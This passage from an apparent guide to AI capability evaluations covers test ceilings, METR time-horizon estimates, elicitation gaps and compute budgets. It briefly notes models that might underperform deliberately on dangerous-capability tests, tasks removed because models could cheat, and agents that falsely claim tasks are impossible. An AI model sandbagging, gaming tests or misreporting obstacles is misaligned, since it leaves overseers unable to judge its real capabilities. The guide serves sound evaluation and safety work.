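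Even with enough data, a similarity score can't show whether the proxy is easier than the target, because swapping the two gives the same score. A two-hour exercise that stands in for a month-long intrusion would score the same as a month-long exercise that stands in for a two-hour intrusion, although a pass means something very different in each case. Similarity scores could help evaluators choose between candidate proxies, but evaluators would still need to list the differences and note whether each one makes the proxy easier or harder.

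### Evidence that tests overstate real ability

Most of the differences listed above make tests easier than real work, so models should do worse at real work than their scores suggest, and there is good evidence that they do. Even *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, says that the real-world meaning of benchmark results is unclear.

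One reason for the gap is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to this method, and notes that it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. Evaluators also prefer tasks with checkable answers, for practical reasons. Tests therefore tend to contain the work models do best, and METR found models weaker on tasks that need judgment.

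Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing time horizons derived from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September 2026, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based horizons are themselves estimates, which Naam converts from a composite of benchmark scores.

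OpenAI's published results are broadly consistent with Naam's figure. The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers research tasks that its staff gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human intervention in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped choice for this purpose, drawn through the middle of those two ranges reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's 12 minutes, though a curve through two points is only a rough check so far outside their range.

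The same curve reaches a 50% success rate at about 2.2 hours, so allowing half the attempts to fail makes the internal horizon roughly eight times as long. Anyone who quotes the 12-minute figure should give the success rate with it.

OpenAI's data also have limitations. An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, that the task lengths were estimates, and that the analysis left out uncertain outcomes. The company changed its method for the November comparison, and warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. Some requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, whereas benchmark designers usually check that their tasks have a solution.

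*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on that model, also suggests a gap but doesn't establish its size. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. These findings concern the pace of research, so they are compatible with a nine-minute horizon but don't confirm it.

The evidence strongly suggests that benchmark-based horizons overstate how reliably models do everyday AI research. Estimates that they overstate it by a factor of 33 or 133 are much less certain, because they depend on the success rate, the conversion from benchmark scores and the mix of tasks. Agents with a short horizon at an 80% success rate can still be useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff complained about agents' research judgment and about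 "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

### Average usefulness and an attacker's best result

A model can be unreliable at ordinary work and still be very capable at something dangerous, so dividing a cyber test's time horizon by 33 does not show that the model is safe. OpenAI's September report contains a warning against drawing that conclusion. On 7 August, the company restricted its model Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

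A model's average success rate on a company's internal work depends on how much of each kind of work the company does, whereas an attacker can choose the tasks that suit the model. For example, EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models.

An agent that succeeds 25% of the time would frustrate an engineer with work due that afternoon, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. This assumes that failures have few consequences and that the attacker can recognise a success. Both are often true when someone searches for software flaws on their own computer, but less so inside a defended network, where one failure may end the operation.

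An attacker with many possible targets doesn't need a good chance against each one. A model that breaks into 1% of companies would be a poor tool against a chosen victim, but a criminal who tried it on 1,000 companies could expect to get into about ten. *Safety case template for frontier AI* identifies this as a gap in its own approach, which measures whether AI makes an attacker more skilled but doesn't yet account for larger or more frequent attacks.

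Whether to count successes that involved human help also depends on the threat. OpenAI's headline success rates cover only tasks that agents completed without intervention. According to its September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An evaluator should exclude those assisted successes if the fear is that a model will act alone, but count them if the fear is that a skilled criminal will use the model, because the criminal can step in as well.

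Workplace data are most relevant when the harm requires reliability, as in a long operation where the attacker has only one chance. They are also more relevant when real-world feedback is slow or unclear, as it often is in laboratory work. Models are at less of a disadvantage in hacking because, as CSIS points out, entire operations take place online and training favours skills that are easy to check. An evaluator therefore has better grounds for discounting a pass on a written biology test than a pass on a hacking test, and should base the size of any discount on evidence about the real activity.

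## Check whether the model has outgrown the test

Even a test that closely resembles the real activity becomes useless once all its tasks are easy for the models. A test's ceiling is the level of ability above which its scores no longer distinguish between models. Models usually approach the ceiling gradually, so an evaluator needs to know how well the scores still distinguish between models at a given level of ability. School examiners have the same problem with strong pupils, and the mathematics they use also works for AI models.

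### How much one task reveals

Examiners place ability and difficulty on the same scale. If θ is an AI model's ability and b is a task's difficulty, the logistic formula gives the chance P that the model passes:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. As its ability rises, its chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and the slope, a, sets the curve's steepness. The formula comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating ability and difficulty together. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) treats METR's time horizons as an application of it.

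An attempt reveals a lot about ability if a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to pass. On the logistic curve, the chance of passing rises with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P). Each result also depends partly on luck, and the variance of a single pass or fail is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information from one attempt:

I = a²P(1 − P)

A task provides the most information about a model's ability when the model passes it half the time. A task that the model passes 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information, and one that it passes 99% of the time about a twenty-fifth. The information from independent tasks adds up. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

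As an invented example, suppose a test has 50 equally hard tasks, each with a slope of 1.5, and each model attempts every task once. For a model whose ability matches the tasks' difficulty, the total information is 50 × 1.5² × 0.25, or about 28, so the standard error is 0.19. Stronger models get the following results.

| Ability above task difficulty | Chance of passing each task | Average score out of 50 | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
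|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0 | 0.19 | Almost zero |
| 1 | 82% | 40.9 | 0.24 | Below 0.01% |
| 2 | 95% | 47.6 | 0.44 | 9% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 49.5 | 0.90 | 58% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 49.9 | 1.90 | 88% |

To convert this to hours, suppose each task takes a person two hours and each unit of ability doubles the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would have a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.6 hours, which is precise enough for most decisions. The interval would be about 5 to 55 hours for a model with a 16-hour horizon, and about 2 to more than 400 hours for one with a 32-hour horizon. These intervals use a standard approximation that is crude near the test's ceiling, where there is more uncertainty above the estimate than below it.

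Luck on a single task also matters more as scores rise. Passing 26 tasks instead of 25 raises a model's estimated ability by 0.05 units, while passing 49 instead of 48 raises it by about 0.5.

A perfect score gives no finite best estimate of a model's ability. If P is the chance of passing each task, the chance of passing all 50 is P⁵⁰, which keeps rising with ability, so a higher estimate always fits the score better. If a statistics program still reports an estimate, it depends on an extra assumption, such as a penalty on extreme values, and the evaluator should identify that assumption.

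A perfect score still gives a lower bound on the model's ability. A model whose ability is 1.86 units above the tasks' difficulty has a 5% chance of passing all 50, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true ability is at least that high. In the two-hour example, this corresponds to a horizon of about seven hours. But the model hasn't attempted any seven-hour tasks, so that figure depends on its success rate falling with task length as the curve predicts.

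Faulty tasks can hide the fact that a model has outgrown the test. Suppose three of the 50 tasks have broken scoring, so no model can pass them. Every sufficiently strong model then scores 47, and the formula gives an ability of 1.83 with a standard error of 0.40. This looks like a precise measurement of a model with room to improve, even if the model could have passed tasks far harder than any in the test. Evaluators should therefore examine the last few failures individually, because such faults are common enough to matter. When METR revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

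### When "no better than the last model" means nothing

Evaluators can reasonably stop testing a new model that scores no higher than one already judged safe, but only if the test could have detected an improvement.

Suppose the old model's ability is three units above the difficulty of the 50 tasks and the new model's is six units above. If each unit doubles the time horizon, the new model can handle tasks eight times as long as the old model can. On average, the old model scores 49.5 and the new one almost exactly 50, and there is a 57% chance that both get perfect scores. A report that the new model is "no better than the last" would fit these scores but badly understate the new model's ability.

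An evaluator would need more than 700 tasks of the same difficulty to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two models. Ten tasks with a difficulty midway between their abilities would usually be enough, because the old model would pass about one and the new model about nine.

If both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes some of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The intervals around two models' scores can then overlap even though the models clearly differ. But the comparison depends on tasks that one model passes and the other fails, and there are almost none when both models score near the test's ceiling. A developer who reports no improvement should also report the smallest improvement that the test would probably have detected.

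Changing the test can also change a model's score. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR used a revised set of tasks to re-estimate the time horizons of the same models it had tested before. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance. Comparing a new model's result on the revised tasks with an old model's result on the original ones could therefore create an apparent improvement or hide a real one. The evaluator should run both models on the new tasks, with equally good agent software and equal computing budgets.

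### How Time Horizon 1.1 ran out of difficulty

METR published the revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. This reduced the uncertainty in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest horizon METR had measured. The upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

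METR acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The timings were also least reliable for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

About three weeks later, METR added a result for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and says it is very hard to distinguish levels of ability in that range. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

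No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so METR got the interval's upper end of 66 hours by extending the fitted curve to more than twice the length of the longest task. An evaluator worried about an operation that would take 160 hours of skilled work can't rule it out because it is above that upper end, since nobody has observed the model failing at a task that long.

On 8 May, 99 days after the revised task set came out, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

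Such a short useful life is hard to avoid when models improve this quickly. On the revised tasks, METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the test useful for about three more months, and timing people on those tasks takes twice as long. In March, Cotra doubted that METR could create similar software tasks hard enough to measure models until the end of the year, but Newsroom America reports that METR's November update adds far longer tasks.

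### How much the 12-hour estimate depends on the analysis

In March 2026 METR published a study of how its results would change under other reasonable methods of analysis. Its standard method uses the logistic formula, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR fits h and β to each model's results, typically from eight attempts per task. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that the family doesn't dominate the fit. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is far below the 50% horizon when the slope is shallow.

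For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would pass 37% of 30-hour tasks. The set therefore has no tasks long enough to show where the model's success rate falls close to zero, and the estimate depends heavily on shorter tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

METR's alternatives move the estimate a long way, and in this table they all lower it.

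| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | – |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | Roughly 10 to 11 h | −10% to −15% |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only, with that correction | 5 h 20 min | −55% |

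The standard curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Each such failure makes a steep curve fit much worse, so the fitted curve is shallower. Because the test has few long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve, the shallower slope raises the 50% horizon.

METR demonstrated this by counting every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

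METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional careless failures and methods that assume no particular formula. It compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each method predicted the missing results. Giving all the models the same slope produced the best predictions. That is a good reason to prefer an estimate of about 8 hours to the standard 12, although this check measures accuracy across the whole set, not only on the longest tasks.

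With the invented test's original slope, a perfect score on 50 two-hour tasks implied a horizon of at least seven hours. With the slope that METR fitted for Opus 4.6, the same score would imply at least 200 hours. An evaluator who has only two-hour tasks can't tell which slope is right for longer ones.

A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the code penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

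The choice of tasks can affect a model's result. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by at most 5% to 10%, but reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%.

METR found little sign that this was due to cheating. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no evidence in simple checks that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for the drop. Those were mainly four machine-learning optimisation tasks. Opus 4.5 had passed them between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed three every time and the fourth 86% of the time. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this kind of work.

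If so, the model's successes were real, and an evaluator has no strong reason to prefer the private-task estimate. More importantly, a handful of tasks can change the result by almost five hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any decision about the analysis, and its published intervals already allow for this uncertainty.

**Errors in human times.** METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When researchers estimate the length instead, the factor is about four.

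Random errors of this size don't cancel out among the longest tasks. A task recorded as taking 20 hours may be a 20-hour task that METR timed correctly or a 10-hour task that an unusually slow person attempted. Overestimates are more common among the longest recorded times, so a model that passes those tasks appears to have a longer horizon than it does.

METR tried two corrections, the simpler of which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which suggests that extreme overestimates of a few tasks' lengths aren't the main reason for the high results.

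The other correction adds more random error to the task times, measures how far the horizons move, and projects the pattern backwards to estimate what they would be without error. This brings the methods' estimates closer together. Four of the curves had put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 to 12 hours, and after the correction their estimates range from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes.

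That agreement offers limited reassurance, because all four use the same backward projection. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase. METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60%.

### A ceiling can also make a model look too capable

A raw score on a test that is too easy understates a strong model's ability because the score can't exceed 100%. A time horizon can overstate it, because the fitted curve can extend too far beyond the hardest task. Most of METR's alternatives lowered the estimates for recent models, so raising an estimate simply because it is near the test's ceiling could make it less accurate.

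Some corrections raise the estimate. METR calculates most task lengths using only the times of people who succeeded. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task would probably take them longer than that, so ignoring the attempt may make the task look shorter than it is. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR acknowledged that counting failed attempts would increase its estimates of task length. It had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

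*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) estimates that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR is right that many of those failures had irrelevant causes, the true increase is probably smaller.

ErnestScribbler also allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact in its standard intervals. This widened the intervals by only 14%. A consistent bias would matter much more. If the people METR timed were all too slow or too fast by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour reading could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals it hired, which is one reason to suspect such a bias.

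The rate of progress is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. This might not hold if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that models are improving quickly, but much less confident that a particular model is below a particular threshold.

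Estimates at higher success rates are also disputed. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and in Moss's analysis the difficult ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. An evaluator concerned about a harm that requires reliability should therefore not treat the 80% figure as a safer version of the 50% figure.

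### Signs that a model is near the ceiling

The most obvious sign that a model has outgrown a test is that it passes most of the tasks, but the overall pass rate can mislead in both directions. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 66 very short tasks, so a model could score high overall and still fail much of the longer work. The evaluator should therefore look at the pass rate on the hardest tasks. If the model passes most of those too, the evaluator can learn little more from the test. If it fails a few, the evaluator should check whether those tasks are hard or broken, because broken tasks can make the model look less capable than it is.

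Another sign is that few tasks are near 50% success. To measure this with the information formula, the evaluator can calculate 4P(1 − P) for each task and add up the results. The total is the number of perfectly matched tasks that would provide the same information. In the invented test, the total for the 50 tasks is 50 for a model at their level, but only about 2 for a model three units above that level and about 0.5 for a model four units above it.

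The values of P should come from the fitted curve or from groups of similar tasks, because a model often passes every attempt at a single task or fails every attempt. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Few of those tasks had a success rate close to 50%, but as a group they were well matched to GPT-5, and a stronger model could have done better on them.

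An interval with no reliable upper limit is a clearer warning. Sometimes the limit is missing, as after a perfect score. More often the program prints a limit longer than any task in the test, like the 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The evaluator should compare the upper limit with the hardest task the model attempted and treat anything beyond that task as extrapolation.

Results that change substantially with the choice of curve are also a warning, and checking for this requires no new tests. The evaluator can fit two or three different curves, then refit them without the easiest tasks, and again without each family of tasks in turn. Before running the checks, they should write down which differences would change their decision.

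For Opus 4.6, the estimates in METR's study range from about 5 to 12 hours. If a developer's capability threshold were four hours on tasks like these, every estimate would be above it, so the choice of estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the threshold were ten hours, the decision would depend on which analysis the developer preferred, so the result shouldn't count as showing that the model is below it. If the threshold were 40 hours, every estimate would be below it, but the test has no tasks that long and can't rule the capability out.

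## Check whether the model was tested at its best

A model can fail a task it is able to do, even if the evaluator chose the task carefully. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 capture-the-flag exercises. One model never engaged with the exercise in at least 30% of its attempts. Almost all its messages in those attempts were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it typically entered in the tool for submitting answers. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve exercises it hadn't tried.

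The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measures and the performance others could get from the same model. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability needs to know what caused the model's failures and how large the gap might be.

### Why a capable model fails

A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but the model may still be able to do the task, so evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse.

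Some models give up instead. On ten exercises that none of the nine models solved, three models claimed that the task was impossible as described, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages, although no user was there to reply. A fourth gave up in a long message. Nobody knows whether these models would have succeeded if they had kept going.

Flaws in the test itself may also make a model look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several organisations. A scoring bug in one set of METR's tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict marking on the CORE-Bench test understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing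 tool often improved performance by over 10%.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined a customer-service test that measures how often an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. Mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the leading agents' results by nearly 50%. This strict measure magnifies such faults, because an agent fails the whole task if they spoil even one attempt.

Sometimes the evaluator isn't really testing the intended model, because the company that runs it uses a compressed version or formats the conversation wrongly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends running a few questions first and comparing the scores with published ones. Settings can also fail to have the intended effect. AISI set two models in its review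 to a high level of reasoning, but they did very little.

Evaluators also usually limit the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can read and write. AISI's review stopped each attempt at 2.5 million. A model that would have succeeded with more tokens, or that succeeds on only one attempt in 20, may appear unable to do the task. Finally, a model might underperform deliberately. One way to check is to train it further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps.

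### METR's elicitation procedure

In 2024, METR published a procedure for finding and correcting such failures. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with it, and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

The evaluator starts by training the model to follow instructions and use tools, then gives it a command line, space to reason and a way to keep track of long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or its software, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

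The evaluator then divides the tasks into a development set, for trying out improvements, and a test set, for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the same tasks they report results on, and the score will overstate how well the model does on new tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this overlap one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

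On a small test, this split leaves few tasks for the final score. A 50-task test would have only 10 to 15. If the model tried each of those once and failed them all, the evaluator could rule out only success rates above about 26% (with 10 tasks) or 18% (with 15) on similar tasks, compared with 6% if it failed all 50. Writing extra development tasks is better, since they can be harmless and needn't be as realistic as the test.

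Next, the evaluator reads the failed attempts on the development set and sorts them by cause.

| Type of failure | Meaning | Examples from METR | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists that would work on almost any task | Refusing; submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left; software that cuts off the instructions | Fix the fault and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
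| Real | No obvious fix exists, and more work may not help | Misunderstanding a difficult technical idea; losing track of earlier information | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | A fix would help here but might do harm on other tasks | Checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out; overusing one tool | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and leave what remains |

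According to METR, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure in the model's behaviour. The errors should also consistently go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, but one that underestimates some and overestimates others may be poor at judging difficulty.

Before running the test set, the evaluator fixes every spurious failure on the development set and tries to reduce the real ones. They can stop when they have dealt with all the main causes, or with the five largest if new ones keep appearing.

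Someone must read every test attempt that earned less than full marks and write down why it fell short, so that an outsider can check the reasons given. With thousands of attempts, evaluators need software to help. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) shows how to build an automatic scanner for refusals, though people still have to check a sample of its labels.

METR also lists warning signs. If the model often fails even the easy tasks, the elicitation was probably poor. If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks. METR would suspect manipulation if the evaluator's choices about which attempts to exclude or repeat substantially lowered the total score.

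At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) showed that outside help can be cheap. They invited teams to enter AI systems in two hacking competitions, offering a total of $7,500 in bounties. The AI teams ranked in the top 5% of a competition with 400 teams and the top 10% of one with 8,000. No in-house team attempted the same challenges, so it's unclear how much the outsiders added.

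### How much computing to allow

METR's companion protocol recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. If a skilled person costs $100 an hour, an evaluator should be willing to spend at least $200 on one attempt at an hour-long task.

Few evaluators appear to allow that much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, much higher than usual. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At those prices, $200 would buy more than 150 million tokens.

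The companion protocol also says that if the 95% interval around a model's score includes the danger threshold, the evaluator should rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below it, and correct statistically for stopping when the result is favorable. If the interval doesn't fall below the threshold, the evaluator should treat the model as above it.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 two-hour hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The model passes eight, a score of 40%. The evaluator reads the 12 failures and calculates two corrected scores. For the first, the evaluator reruns most of the spurious failures and leaves the trade-offs as failures. For the second, the evaluator counts all the spurious failures and trade-offs as successes.

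| Cause of failure | Type | Tasks | Passes gained by fixing and rerunning | Passes gained by counting as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Spurious | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct answer rejected for an extra space | Spurious | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped to ask a user for help | Spurious | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ran out of tokens while checking every step | Trade-off | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Misunderstood the software flaw | Real | 4 | 0 | 0 |
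| **Score, including the original eight passes** | | | **12 of 20 (60%)** | **16 of 20 (80%)** |

If the developer's early-warning threshold were 50%, the original score would be below it and both corrected scores above it.

The 60% figure is a better estimate of what the model can do, because it relies on tasks the model completed. The 80% figure assumes that the model would have passed every task it refused or abandoned. It is useful as an easy check, because if even that score had been below 50%, the evaluator could have skipped the reruns.

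Rerunning only the failed tasks can inflate a model's score, because the model gets another chance at tasks it failed through bad luck but keeps its lucky passes. Rerunning refusals doesn't cause this bias, since the model never made a real attempt. To compare two models fairly, however, the evaluator should apply the fix to both and rerun every task.

The four real failures may not be permanent either. "Real" means only that the evaluator saw no obvious fix. METR acknowledges that better agent software might remove some of these failures, though it is hard to build. Meta's evaluators could reasonably have classified most of GPT-4 Turbo's failures as real before the Naptime project turned many of them into successes with better tools.

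### Gaps that researchers have measured

Early work suggested that improving a finished model could cost far less than training a larger one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some techniques gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost.

METR (2024) measured the gap on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server or answering science questions with web access. With the same simple agent software, the raw version of GPT-4 passed 5% of them and OpenAI's June 2023 version passed 30%. METR then added more tools, better prompts and a scoring model trained on 8,947 human ratings, which chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, since each figure had a margin of error of about six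 points.

OpenAI's training therefore helped about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. An evaluator who tests a model before such training could badly underestimate it. METR's own smaller gain is tentative evidence that a well-trained model is hard to improve dramatically. However, METR lacked full access to the weights, and its tasks weren't specifically dangerous ones. OpenAI may have put less effort into training the model for dangerous tasks.

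Later evidence from hacking suggests that considerable gaps can remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders reportedly used better agent software to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had found. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) studied attackers who use a small computing budget to improve an agent. Even basic refining of the prompt could achieve more than repeating the attempt. An evaluator who only runs a fixed agent many times will miss this improvement.

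### What larger computing budgets reveal

The most systematic recent measurements come from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task ten times, and the researchers used simple methods that would work on any test. The last column below shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

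| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | New budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
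| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the token budget grew by less than half. Relative to the budget increase, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens making almost no difference, since its budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

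Extra attempts can help on tests where extra tokens help little. In the same study, letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. On HealthBench, where longer work had helped little, splitting the same budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%.

These gains depend on whether anyone can tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they didn't. Even the 9 points overstate the gain, because the study counted correct answers that the model later abandoned. Hackers often get such feedback at once, so a cyber test should usually provide it. A biology test that did the same could overstate how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

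In cybersecurity, larger token budgets improve results enough to change decisions. About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks yielded a success only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

The horizon rises so much because a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task grew roughly in line with the time a person would take. No model completed the 20-hour simulated attack, "The Last Ones", with fewer than 30 million tokens.

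If the same relationship held for the 160-hour intrusion, it would take four to eight times as many tokens, or roughly 130 to 240 million. This is only a rough estimate, because individual tasks vary widely around the trend. But a model that failed the intrusion with a 50-million-token budget might have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

A small token budget can also hide a newer model's advantage over older ones, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates about 60% steeper growth in cyber time horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer who finds no improvement with a small budget should repeat the comparison with a large one.

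To check whether a budget is big enough, an evaluator can plot the success rate against the number of tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

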